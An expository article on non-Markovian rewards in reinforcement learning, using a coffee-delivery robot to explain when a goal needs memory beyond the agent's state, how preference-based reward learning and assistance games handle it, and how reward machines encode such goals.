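# Human rewards that depend on history the agent's state leaves out

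## Goals that depend on more than the agent's state records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent, such as a robot or a piece of software, learns how to act from numerical rewards. Whoever sets the task expresses a goal through the rewards, and the agent looks for behaviour that collects the most reward over time. The standard theory assumes that each reward depends only on the agent's description of the present situation.

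Many human goals break this assumption. Gaon and Brafman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, mention a reward for serving food only if somebody washed their hands beforehand and has kept them clean since. Rens and Raskin (2020), in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, point to the emergency shutdown of a nuclear power plant, where operations must follow a specific order. If the agent's description of the present omits this history, the same act in what looks like the same situation can deserve a reward one time and not another. Researchers call such rewards non-Markovian. They matter for AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, because the usual methods for learning a person's goal are limited to rewards that the agent's description can express.

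### States, rewards and returns

The *agent's state* is the description of the present situation that the agent uses to choose an action. It may omit things that the person knows or cares about. After each action, the world moves to a next state, perhaps with some randomness, and the agent receives a reward. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The *history* is the sequence of states and actions so far. A *trajectory* is a recorded run of behaviour, or a segment of one, that a person can watch and judge.

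A *Markov decision process* (MDP) puts this into symbols. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s, a, s')$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. If the agent receives rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2$ and so on along a trajectory, its *return* is

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

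When $\gamma$ is below 1, later rewards add less to the return. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 for the sixth action adds $0.9^5$, or about 0.59. The agent's problem is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

"Markov" refers to the property that the present state makes the past irrelevant, and an MDP assumes it twice. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, which makes it a *Markov reward*. The standard algorithms lean heavily on the second assumption. They rest on Bellman's equation for the best expected return obtainable from each state,

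$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,[R(s, a, s') + \gamma V(s')],$$

which attaches a single number to a state however the agent got there. For discounted rewards over unlimited time, as Gaon and Brafman recall, some optimal policy then needs to look at nothing except the current state.

### The coffee robot

Gaon and Brafman's main example is a robot that should bring coffee only if someone asked for it. In a small version, the robot moves between an office, a hall and a kitchen. Its state records its position, whether it is carrying coffee, and whether the person in the office is currently asking for coffee, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states. A request stays outstanding until coffee arrives. Delivering coffee earns +1 if a request is outstanding and −1 otherwise.

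| Step | State in run A | State in run B | Action in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | office, no coffee, **asking** | office, no coffee, silent | go to hall |
| 1 | hall, no coffee, silent | hall, no coffee, silent | go to kitchen |
| 2 | kitchen, no coffee, silent | kitchen, no coffee, silent | take coffee |
| 3 | kitchen, coffee, silent | kitchen, coffee, silent | go to hall |
| 4 | hall, coffee, silent | hall, coffee, silent | go to office |
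| 5 | office, coffee, silent | office, coffee, silent | deliver |
| Reward for delivery | +1 | −1 | |

The runs differ only in their first row. At step 5, the state, the action and the next state (office, no coffee, silent) are the same in both runs, so a function $R(s, a, s')$ must give both deliveries the same reward, even though the goal requires different rewards.

An agent that treats the reward as Markov will learn something close to the average reward. If seven in ten deliveries from that state answer an earlier request, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the agent learns to deliver every time, wrongly in three cases out of ten. If only three in ten do, the average is −0.4, and it learns to keep the coffee. (The proportions will themselves drift as the robot changes its habits.) Gaon and Brafman describe the same outcome, in which the agent may learn always to make coffee or never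 to make it, whatever the user requests, depending on how often people ask and how large the penalty for making it is.

The robot can partly solve the problem without memory. A request is certainly outstanding while the person is asking, so the robot can fetch a cup in advance, wait in the office, and hand it over only when it hears the person ask. It will never earn −1 that way. But if the person asks and falls silent while the robot is fetching the next cup, the request goes unanswered until the person asks again.

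### A property of the reward and the state together

A reward is non-Markovian if two histories can end in the same state, action and next state but earn different rewards. Whether a reward is Markovian can therefore depend on what the state includes. The coffee robot's reward becomes Markovian if its state includes one extra bit, $b$, for "a request is outstanding". The bit switches to 1 whenever the person is asking, switches to 0 after a delivery if the person is then silent, and otherwise keeps its value. Delivery then earns +1 when $b = 1$ and −1 when $b = 0$. The extra bit doubles the number of combinations from 12 to 24, but the six in which the person is asking and $b = 0$ never occur, so the robot has 18 states.

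The original state together with such a memory is called the *augmented state*. Later work often writes the memory as a *reward machine*, a small finite-state machine that tracks events and outputs rewards. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that depends even more plainly on the choice of state. The agent's state holds only its x and y position, and each step in a treasure zone gives a reward of −1 for the first 50 steps and +1 afterwards. The reward becomes Markov if the state also includes a clock.

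In principle, the whole history can always serve as the state, but the number of possible states grows quickly with the length of the history. The coffee robot's last five states alone allow $12^5$ = 248,832 sequences, though the goal required only one bit. Finding that bit takes knowledge of the goal, which a learning agent may not have, and the agent may also be unable to choose its state variables.

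### The origin of the problem

This form of the problem goes back to planning research in the 1990s. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove observed that one can usually find a state space in which a robot's actions have Markovian effects, but natural Markov rewards can be harder to find. In their coffee example, the agent is rewarded in states where coffee has just arrived, but only if someone requested it earlier, perhaps within some number of steps. They list similar goals, including responding to commands in time and maintaining safety constraints.

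Bacchus and colleagues defined a *decision process with non-Markovian reward*, or NMRDP, which keeps the states, actions and transition probabilities of an MDP but defines the reward on the entire sequence of states so far, $R(\langle s_0, \dots, s_n \rangle)$. Bellman's method no longer applies directly, and a policy may have to map histories, rather than states, to actions. Because nobody can list a reward for each of infinitely many histories, they assigned rewards to statements in a temporal logic, a formal language for describing order in time. Their algorithm then pairs each state with a label that summarises the relevant past. The enlarged process must reproduce the original transition probabilities and give the same reward at the end of every corresponding history. They proved that an optimal policy for such a process yields an optimal policy for the original one. A year earlier,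 Boutilier and Puterman had suggested adding variables to handle simple requests. The 1996 paper automated this step for a much wider class of goals.

How much memory must be added to the state varies greatly with the goal. Recording whether something has happened at least once takes one bit, however long the agent runs. A reward that depends on whether something was true exactly $n$ steps ago can force the agent to distinguish $2^n$ pasts, or 1,024 for $n = 10$. No encoding avoids this, because any two of those pasts can lead to different rewards later.

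Bacchus and colleagues also assumed that the agent always knows which state it is in, so it can keep its label up to date by observing each state. For the coffee robot, this assumption means that it heard the request, which is true in run A but may not be true in an office.

### Forgotten requests and unseen requests

In run A, the robot observed the request at step 0 of the history but did not store it. Adding one bit of memory fixes this.

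Suppose that before run C begins, the person asks a colleague in the corridor for coffee, out of the robot's hearing, and the request is still outstanding when the robot arrives with a cup. The robot's record of run C matches its record of run B in every row of the table, but the delivery earns +1 in run C and −1 in run B. The reward is no longer a function of the robot's history, so remembering more of that history cannot separate the two cases. The robot can still estimate the probability $q$ that a request is outstanding, given everything it has observed. Delivering then has an expected reward of $q - (1 - q) = 2q - 1$, which is positive only if $q$ exceeds one half. To do better, the robot needs new information, such as a message from the colleague, a reading from another sensor, or the person's answer to a question.

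The literature tends to run the two omissions together. Rens and Raskin list missing features and partially observed states in a single item among their reasons for studying non-Markovian rewards. Early and colleagues write the person's judgement of a trajectory as

$$G = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t),$$

where $h$ is a hidden state that builds up over time and $\delta$ is the rule that updates it. They allow $h$ to stand either for an outside fact that the human can detect and the state excludes, or for something in the human's own psychology, such as mood. But $\delta$ takes in nothing except the previous hidden state and the agent's states and actions. The formula covers the forgotten request, with $h$ as the missing bit. It does not cover the one in the corridor, unless that request leaves some trace in what the robot records.

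The same distinction limits Gaon and Brafman's claim that added information can always make the model Markovian "except for pathological cases". The claim is fair for a reward that depends on the agent's own history. But a reward that depends on a conversation a person overheard and the robot did not is hardly pathological, and the robot cannot compute the missing variable even though it exists.

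### One state for the person and the machine

So far, the reward has been given as part of the problem. In alignment research, the agent usually has to learn the reward from a person, and the state is chosen before that learning starts.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from observed behaviour, assuming the behaviour is roughly optimal for it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set the problem in an MDP and represented the reward as either a table over a finite set of states or a linear function of state features. Such methods still typically assume access during training to the whole MDP except its reward, according to *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025). *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a learner that can choose the dynamics under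 which the expert acts, but the unknown reward is still a function $r(s, a)$ of the current state and action. Suppose such a learner watches a human assistant do the coffee robot's job and records the same 12 states. It will see the assistant sometimes leave for the kitchen and sometimes stay put in the same recorded state. Because the reward can't depend on the request, the learner has little choice but to attribute the difference to noise or indifference.

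*Assistance games* build the assumption into their rules. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), a human and a robot act in the same world and both receive the human's reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $a^H$ and $a^R$ are their actions. Both observe the current state $s$ at every step, but only the human knows the parameter $\theta$, which encodes what the human values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of policies then depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$. This result does not apply to the coffee robot with its 12 states, which could know exactly how much the person values a requested coffee and dislikes an unrequested one, and still not know whether to hand over the cup. $\theta$ cannot record the request either, because it stays fixed for the whole game while requests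 come and go.

Later versions define the reward in the same way. The game in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), where human and robot take turns, defines the shared reward on the world state and leaves only the goal parameter private. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Each goal is a finished arrangement of blocks, and the reward is +1 for a correct placement or removal and −1 for a wrong one. None of these goals includes a preference for putting the walls up before the roof. The assistant's policy takes the whole history as input, but uses it to infer which house the person has in mind, and the order of building doesn't affect which placements and removals are rewarded as correct.

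A modeller can include outstanding requests in the world state, which is enough to handle a request that the robot heard. To handle the one in the corridor, the modeller must also drop the assumption that both players see everything. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) does this by giving the human and the assistant separate observations of a common world, so the human can know about a request that the assistant has to infer or ask about. However, the reward is a function of the world state, so the modeller must still think to include outstanding requests in it.

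## Testing whether a goal needs memory, and whether memory is enough

The coffee robot's designer could easily add a bit for outstanding requests because they already knew that requests mattered. For a less familiar goal, a designer can find out what matters by asking the person about pairs of runs.

### The paired-history test

The test compares two histories that end in the same agent state and are followed by the same continuation, meaning the same further actions and states. If the person values the continuation differently after the two histories, no reward defined on that state matches the goal. A Markov reward would give the continuation the same return in both cases, because that return depends only on the states and actions within it. The converse also holds, because a non-Markovian reward by definition gives some single step different rewards after two histories that end in the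 same state, and that step can serve as the continuation.

Runs A and B both reach the hall at step 1, without coffee and with the person silent. Without discounting, the continuation "fetch a cup and deliver it" is then worth +1 in run A and −1 in run B, so the 12-state description fails the test.

The question must be only about the continuation. If the robot knocked over a plant early in one run, the person may rate that whole run lower even though they value the coffee just as much. A designer can avoid this by offering the same two continuations after each history and checking whether the person's preference reverses. A reversal would mean that they want the robot to deliver the coffee after the opening of run A but to keep it after the opening of run B. A broken plant can't affect either comparison, because it would be part of both options.

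Testing only for preference reversals misses cases where history changes how strongly a person prefers an action. Suppose a delivery earns +3 after an urgent request and +1 after an ordinary one, while ignoring either request earns 0. The person prefers delivery both times, yet the history matters. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, show how to compare such gaps by asking about choices between gambles. One coin flip leads to either the urgent request being answered or the ordinary one being ignored. The other leads to either the urgent request being ignored or the ordinary one being answered. Somebody who cared equally about both requests would be indifferent between the coin flips. This person expects 1.5 from the first and 0.5 from the second, so picks the first.

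One clear positive result is enough to reject a state, provided the person's answers are consistent. Negative results prove much less, because the test may end before a relevant past event makes a difference. For example, a continuation that stops before the robot reaches the office cannot show that requests matter. Whoever runs the test therefore needs some idea beforehand of which past events could matter and when their effects would appear.

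### What a Markov reward costs when the test is positive

A designer might fit a Markov reward anyway and hope that the error is small. Suppose that 60% of the deliveries in the data followed a request. The least-squares reward for delivering is the number $r$ that minimises

$$0.6\,(1 - r)^2 + 0.4\,(-1 - r)^2,$$

which is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Keeping the cup earns 0, so the robot always delivers. The fit is very poor, with a mean squared error of 0.96 where a constant guess of 0 would give 1.00. But the robot's behaviour depends only on the sign of $r$.

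If the robot moves to a quieter office, where only 10% of its deliveries answer a request, each delivery is worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average, but the robot's estimate is still 0.2. Over 100 trips it scores −80. A robot that never delivered would score 0, and one that remembered requests would score 10.

Collecting more data in the first office would not have helped, because the estimate converges to 0.2. Checking the reward on held-out data from that office would not have helped either, because no other Markov reward does better there.

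Better demonstrators can make the robot behave worse. Suppose the data come from a human assistant who keeps track of requests and brings unwanted coffee only once in 20 deliveries. The fitted reward is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The robot treats coffee as almost always welcome and brings it to everyone, because the data record the assistant's deliveries but not the remembered requests that made them welcome.

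### From rankings of runs to a reward

People often find it easier to rank runs than to score them. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025) go from a ranking to a Markov reward in two steps. They first assign every run a utility, a number that agrees with the ranking. Then they look for a Markov reward whose returns come close to those utilities.

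Even the first step requires a choice that the ranking doesn't determine. Drago and colleagues give an example with three trajectories. One policy produces the best and the middle trajectory half the time each. Another produces the best 80% of the time and the worst 20%. If the utilities from best to worst are 4, 2 and 0, the policies' expected utilities are 3 and 3.2. If they are 4, 2 and −2, the expected utilities are 3 and 2.8, which reverses the order. One policy beats another under every utility that fits a complete ranking only if, for each $n$, it is at least as likely to produce one of the $n$ best trajectories (and more likely for some $n$). Neither policy in the example meets this condition, because the second is more likely to produce the best trajectory and the first is more likely to produce one of the best two.

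Drago and colleagues also let the person call two runs incomparable, which most work on learning from preferences does not allow. The utility then needs several components, and one run counts as better only if it scores at least as high on all of them and higher on at least one. Finding the smallest sufficient number of components is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. They therefore offer a faster method that may use more components than necessary.

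For the second step, they choose the utilities $u$ and the reward $r$ together to minimise the squared mismatch

$$\eta^* = \min_{u,\,r} \lVert u - Br \rVert^2.$$

The matrix $B$ records which state and action occur at each stage of each trajectory, so $Br$ lists the returns. The best trajectory must have utility 1 and the worst 0, with neighbours in the ranking at least $\varepsilon$ apart. The reward may depend on the stage as well as the state and action. If $\eta^*$ is zero, a Markov reward reproduces the ranking exactly. If it is not, Drago and colleagues prove a bound on the loss from using the fitted reward, measured by comparing the best policies under $u$ and under $r$. The loss is at most $2\sqrt{\eta^*}$ for a complete ranking and $2\sqrt{m\eta^*}$ for a utility with $m$ components.

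The coffee robot shows how much this guarantee is worth. Suppose the person ranks four runs as follows:

| Run | Utility |
|---|---|
| Requested, delivered | 1 |
| Not requested, kept | $x$ |
| Requested, kept | $y$ |
| Not requested, delivered | 0 |

A Markov reward can depend on the person's asking at step 0 and on the delivery at step 5, but not on the combination. The returns of the first two runs must therefore have the same sum as those of the last two. The corresponding utilities add up to $1 + x$ and $y$. Least squares spreads the difference evenly over the four runs, so $\eta = (1 + x - y)^2/4$. This is smallest when $x$ and $y$ are as close as the constraint allows, which gives $\eta^* = (1 + \varepsilon)^2/4$ and a bound of $1 + \varepsilon$. But all the utilities lie between 0 and 1, so no policy could lose more than 1 anyway. The bound is therefore uninformative, even though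 the state lacks only one bit of memory that the goal needs.

A second weakness is that the method picks the utilities as well as the reward, so it measures the mismatch against whichever utilities are easiest to fit. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it might set $x = 0.55$ and $y = 0.45$, although the person may think that an ignored request is nearly as bad as unwanted coffee. The size of $\eta^*$ is therefore a poor measure of the harm to the person, and it is more useful to check whether $\eta^*$ is zero. With the bit for outstanding requests in the state, the reward at step 5 can take a different value for each of the four runs, and $\eta^*$ falls to zero. A designer can test a proposed memory this way, at least on the runs that the person has ranked.

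### The smallest sufficient memory

Two histories that end in the same agent state can share a memory value if every continuation would earn the same rewards after either one. Grouping histories this way shows how much memory a goal needs, because the memory must have one value for each group. For the coffee robot, there are two groups in each state where the person is silent and one in each state where the person is asking, which gives the 6 × 2 + 6 = 18 states found earlier. For a person who welcomes three coffees a day and dislikes every further one, a count of 0, 1, 2 or "3 or more" is enough. The treasure zone of Early and colleagues, where the reward changes sign after 50 steps, needs a clock that counts from 0 to 50 and then stops, so 51 values are enough however long the agent runs.

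Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, proves a version of this for preferences that need not be sums of rewards at all. His decision maker chooses how much to consume in each of finitely many periods, and past consumption can change what they want now, as a habit does. He calls the current physical state together with the necessary memory a *preference-augmented state*. Two histories share one if they meet three conditions:

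1. They end in the same physical state.
2. The person is indifferent between them under every common plan for the future.
3. They still meet these conditions after any common next step.

The third condition is needed because a preference between two histories can balance out over an uncertain future. Suppose that one history leaves the person better off if it rains tomorrow and worse off if it doesn't, and the other does the reverse. If rain and sun are equally likely, the person may be indifferent between the histories today under every plan, but won't be once tomorrow's weather is known. If the memory merged the two histories today, it would lose a distinction needed tomorrow.

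Haskell's theorem requires the person to have a complete, consistent and continuous ranking of histories paired with plans. The ranking must agree with a given valuation of complete histories at the end. It must also be *dynamically consistent*, meaning that if the person would prefer one plan to another whatever happens next, they prefer it now. More consumption today must be better if the future is equally good, and today's consumption must not change how the person ranks risky futures. For each risky future, the available plans must include a risk-free one worth exactly as much.

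Under these conditions, the augmented states support a step-by-step evaluation of the person's preferences, and the memory is minimal. Any other memory that supports such an evaluation contains at least as much information, in the sense that one can compute Haskell's memory from it. The person's best plan then follows from a generalised form of Bellman's equation,

$$J_t(x) = \max_c W_t\big(x, c, M_t(x, J_{t+1})\big),$$

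where $x$ is the augmented state and $c$ is consumption. $M_t$ reduces the uncertain value of the next period to a single number, and $W_t$ combines that number with consumption today. If $M_t$ is the ordinary expectation and $W_t$ adds a reward to the discounted future value, this is the usual equation on an augmented state.

The equation also requires that the options open to the agent depend only on the augmented state. Suppose the coffee machine locks after ten cups until somebody cleans it. The person may not care how many cups the machine has made, but the robot still has to count them if its state doesn't already include the number.

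The theorem, as stated, does not cover the coffee robot. Haskell's physical state changes by itself, like the weather, whereas the robot's position depends on what it does. The memory Haskell constructs can also be larger than an agent needs to choose well. If a person rates every plan lower by the same amount after a bad year, condition 2 still treats a bad year and a good year as different, even though the person would choose the same plan after both. The construction also defines the right amount of memory without giving a way to find it, because it compares histories under every possible plan, which nobody could ask a person to do.

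### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

The coffee robot's state left out an event that mattered. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked more generally which goals a Markov reward can express when the environment and its states are fixed. They considered goals stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, and proved that each form includes some goals that no Markov reward can express.

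One small counterexample covers all three. It has two states and two actions, and the agent should choose a different action in each state. Picture a cook who serves soup or pasta on Monday and again on Tuesday, for a diner who wants a change. The state is the day. Write $m_s$ and $m_p$ for the rewards of soup and pasta on Monday, and $t_s$ and $t_p$ for Tuesday. The returns are

| Menu | Return | Diner's view |
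|---|---|---|
| Soup, then pasta | $m_s + \gamma t_p$ | good |
| Pasta, then soup | $m_p + \gamma t_s$ | good |
| Soup twice | $m_s + \gamma t_s$ | bad |
| Pasta twice | $m_p + \gamma t_p$ | bad |

The two good returns have the same total as the two bad ones, so the good menus can't both beat both bad ones. Nor can a reward make the good menus the only optimal ones. If both good menus reach the highest possible return $V$, the bad returns also total $2V$. Neither can exceed $V$, so both equal $V$ and the bad menus are optimal too. A set of acceptable policies is a special case of a ranking of policies, with the acceptable ones above the rest, so the example also shows that there are rankings no reward can express.

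In another example from Abel and colleagues, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state records only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies, one for each direction, better than all others.

They also show how to test whether a suitable reward exists for any of the three forms. A linear program, which finds numbers that satisfy a set of linear conditions, either finds such a reward or shows that none exists, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. For a ranking of trajectories, each comparison becomes one inequality between returns. In the coffee robot example, these inequalities contradict each other. Run A requires that delivering in the final state earn more than keeping the cup, and run B requires that it earn less.

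Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and ran the test on them. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible, and the share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because the sets were random rather than based on human goals, these shares don't measure how often a real person's wishes will fail the test.

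A designer can sometimes avoid adding memory by using more than one reward. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, gives each action a vector of rewards and accepts a policy if every component of its expected return reaches a threshold. For the cook, with the two days alternating forever and $\gamma = 0.9$, his solution requires the discounted count of pasta days to be between 2 and 8. Never serving pasta gives 0, always serving it gives 10, and serving it on one of the two days gives about 5, so the good policies pass and the bad ones fail. Miura proves that enough components can always separate acceptable from unacceptable deterministic policies if no acceptable policy takes each action in each state with the same discounted frequency as an unacceptable one.

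The thresholds fail once policies can be randomised. A cook who tosses a coin every day has a discounted count of exactly 5 and passes, yet repeats the previous day's dish half the time. No other thresholds would help, because the coin-tosser's average use of each dish on each day is exactly halfway between those of the two good policies, and so meets any threshold that both of them meet. Excluding this cook requires remembering yesterday's dish.

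### The axiom behind the failures

Bowling and colleagues identify the assumption that such goals violate. They start with a person's preferences over histories and gambles between them, and assume that these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The preferences must be complete and transitive. For any option ranked between a better and a worse one, some gamble between those two must be equally good (continuity), and mixing two options with the same third option in the same proportion must not change which is preferred (independence). If the axioms hold, every history $h$ has a utility $u(h)$, and the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility.

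For any goal that satisfies the four axioms, a complete memory of the history is enough to define a reward. When step $t$ follows history $h$, the agent receives $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$, and these rewards add up to the utility of the whole run. But each reward may depend on everything that has happened so far.

For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. In terms of utilities, it requires that for any step $t$ and any two futures $A$ and $B$,

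$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)],$$

with $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. An earlier step may shrink the difference between two futures, by the same factor for every pair of futures, but may never reverse it. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, represents them.

The diner breaks the fifth axiom. Let $A$ be pasta on Tuesday and $B$ be soup. After soup on Monday the diner prefers $A$, and after pasta on Monday the diner prefers $B$. Whatever the sign of $u(A) - u(B)$, multiplying it by factors of zero or more can't produce both a positive and a negative difference. It is the reversal from the paired-history test again. (The urgent request is less clear-cut. A step-dependent discount could make everything after an ordinary request matter a third as much. But that would shrink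 the stakes of everything else that follows as well as those of the coffee.)

The usual reply to these counterexamples is to build a state that includes the missing history. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach, and Bowling and colleagues report that a simple procedure for constructing states resolves the two-action example. For the cook, the state can record Monday's dish, and the reward can be 1 on Tuesday for serving the other one. A designer who can add such a variable loses little. The original result is a serious limit mainly for designers who must work with a fixed state or haven't noticed that the diner wants variety, because no Markov reward on the existing state will express their goal.

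This repair does not work for one of Abel and Dabney's counterexamples. In it, one policy is acceptable and another is unacceptable, although they differ only in how they act in a state the agent never reaches. Both policies produce the same histories, so no amount of memory can distinguish them. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that people judge policies only by the histories they produce, which seems reasonable for most goals.

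### Risk, discounting and possibility

Some goals that look like further counterexamples need only a particular kind of memory, but no kind of memory is enough for goals that violate one of the first four axioms.

Attitudes to risk include both kinds. Suppose a person values a total reward $G$ at $f(G)$, where each extra unit adds less than the one before, and wants the highest expected value of $f(G)$. The agent needs to remember only its running total. When the total rises from $g$ to $g + r$, the agent receives a reward of $f(g + r) - f(g)$, and these rewards sum to $f(G)$ minus a constant.

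Penalising variance is different because it can make the best policy depend on the past. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between an action worth 0 and one worth 1. Suppose the two chances are equal and the score is the mean of the total minus three times its variance. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, and a score of 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, and a score of 1. Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to the fifth axiom and propose enlarging the state to fix it.

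That remedy works for the best policy, since a reward for finishing with a total of exactly 1 would produce it, but not for the person's whole ranking, because the variance penalty also violates independence. A certain total of 1 scores higher than an even chance of 1 or 2. Mixing each option half and half with a certain total of 2 reverses the order: the first mixture scores 0.75 and the second about 1.19. No utility function on histories can reproduce such a ranking, however much the agent remembers. The penalty isn't dynamically consistent in Haskell's sense either. Once the first reward has arrived, it no longer adds variance, and choosing 1 scores highest in both cases under the same formula. Bowling and colleagues find similar reversals for goals that maximise one expected reward subject to a limit on another.

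To combine objectives with different discount rates, an agent needs to know the step number. Suppose a household discounts comfort by 0.9 per step and savings by 0.99, and in some state the agent must choose between 1 unit of comfort and 0.5 units of savings. At step 0, comfort is worth more, 1 to 0.5. At step 10, comfort is worth $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, and the savings are worth $0.5 \times 0.99^{10}$, or about 0.45. The better choice in the same state has changed, so no Markov reward with a single fixed discount factor can represent the household's preferences. If the agent knows the step number $t$, the designer can multiply the comfort reward by $(0.9/0.99)^t$ and discount everything by 0.99. The step count can't stop at 50, because the exchange rate between comfort and savings changes at every step. Bowling and colleagues credit Silviu Pitis with arguing that one fixed discount factor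 cannot capture every preference that seems rational. They also cite a later proof by Pitis, Bailey and Ba that some problems with several objectives do not reduce to a single scalar objective.

*Modal* goals concern what an agent could do rather than what it does. One example is that a robot should never go anywhere from which it couldn't return to its charger. Suppose a robot goes down a ramp in each of two buildings and records the same states and actions, but the second ramp is too slippery to climb back up. The robot has broken the rule only in the second building, but its history is the same in both, so remembering more of it doesn't help. The robot needs to know how its environment works. A designer who knows the building can work out which positions allow a return and penalise the others with an ordinary Markov reward. That reward may be wrong in another building, and there may be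 no single reward that works in both. Abel and Dabney's team proved that a goal can be expressible in each of several environments even though no one reward expresses it in all of them.

### An event that the robot never observed

The corridor request, which the robot never heard, calls for a stricter version of the paired-history test. To find out whether a goal needs memory, the designer compares histories that end in the same state. To find out whether memory is enough, the designer must compare runs in which the robot's entire records are identical. Run B, without a request, and run C, with the corridor request, are such a pair, and because the person values the delivery differently in them, memory is not enough. (If they give different answers on different days about one and the same run, the difference may instead come from the person's own inconsistency.)

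The hidden variable in Early and colleagues' model shares this limit, since it must follow from past states and actions. It also must not influence later states.

In run C, the robot has only the probability $q$ that a request is outstanding, so its expected reward for delivering is $2q - 1$, which is −0.4 at $q = 0.3$. What it sees may still improve its estimate. Suppose that people who are waiting for coffee look up 60% of the time when the robot arrives, and others 20% of the time. If the person looks up, $q$ rises from 0.3 to 0.18/0.32, or about 0.56, and the expected reward for delivering becomes +0.125. If not, $q$ falls to about 0.18. The robot gets this evidence only because the hidden request influences what it sees next, and the model of Early and colleagues rules out that influence.

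A designer can also help by seeing relevant events that the agent doesn't and sending it rewards based on them, which Bowling and colleagues allow for. If the designer was in the corridor, the robot in run C will correctly receive +1 for delivering. But the robot had to decide whether to deliver before it received that reward.

The robot can avoid guessing by first asking the person whether a request is outstanding. If the answer is truthful, the robot delivers only when there is a request and earns $q$ on average. If it guesses instead, it earns at most the larger of 0 and $2q - 1$ on average. A truthful answer therefore raises the average reward by the smaller of $q$ and $1 - q$. At $q = 0.3$ this gain is 0.3, whereas waiting to see whether the person looks up adds only 0.04. The gain from asking is largest, 0.5, when the robot is completely unsure. At $q = 0.95$, the robot should interrupt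 the person only if the interruption reduces the reward by less than 0.05.

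## Writing the goal as a reward machine

The coffee robot's designer needs one bit of memory, a rule for updating it and a reward that depends on it. A reward machine provides all three. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced reward machines in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, mainly to speed up learning. They pointed out that somebody always has to program an agent's reward, yet the agent usually has no access to that program. An agent with access can identify the task's stages and which of them earn rewards.

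### The parts of a reward machine

The designer first names a finite set $E$ of events that matter to the goal. For the coffee robot, these are "asked" and "delivered". At each step, a labelling function $L$ takes the state, the action and the next state, and returns the set of events that occurred, $\sigma = L(s, a, s')$, which may be empty.

The machine that reads these labels consists of

- a finite set $U$ of nodes,
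- an initial node $u_0$,
- a transition function $\delta_u(u, \sigma)$, which gives the next node,
- a reward output $\delta_r(u, \sigma)$, which gives the reward for the step.

If the task can end, the machine also has terminal nodes, after which there are no more rewards.

Toro Icarte and colleagues call this a *simple* reward machine. In their general version, refined in the longer study *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2022), each node outputs a whole reward function of $s$, $a$ and $s'$, so the reward can depend on details that no event label records, such as how much force a robot puts on its joints. A general reward machine with one node can express any Markov reward.

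### The coffee machine

The robot's machine needs two nodes, $u_0$ for "no request outstanding" and $u_1$ for "request outstanding". The event "asked" occurs when the person is asking in the next state, and "delivered" occurs when the robot hands over a cup. Each cell gives the reward and the next node:

| Node | No event | Asked | Delivered | Delivered and asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | 0, stay | 0, go to $u_1$ | −1, stay | −1, go to $u_1$ |
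| $u_1$ | 0, stay | 0, stay | +1, go to $u_0$ | +1, stay |

Suppose the person asks twice, the robot delivers one cup and then another, and the person asks again just as the second cup arrives. The robot then brings a third. Steps without events change nothing, so the table leaves them out:

| Events | Node before | Reward | Node after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked | $u_0$ | 0 | $u_1$ |
| Asked | $u_1$ | 0 | $u_1$ |
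| Delivered | $u_1$ | +1 | $u_0$ |
| Delivered and asked | $u_0$ | −1 | $u_1$ |
| Delivered | $u_1$ | +1 | $u_0$ |

The second cup earns −1 because the machine records only whether a request is outstanding, so the first cup answers the first two requests.

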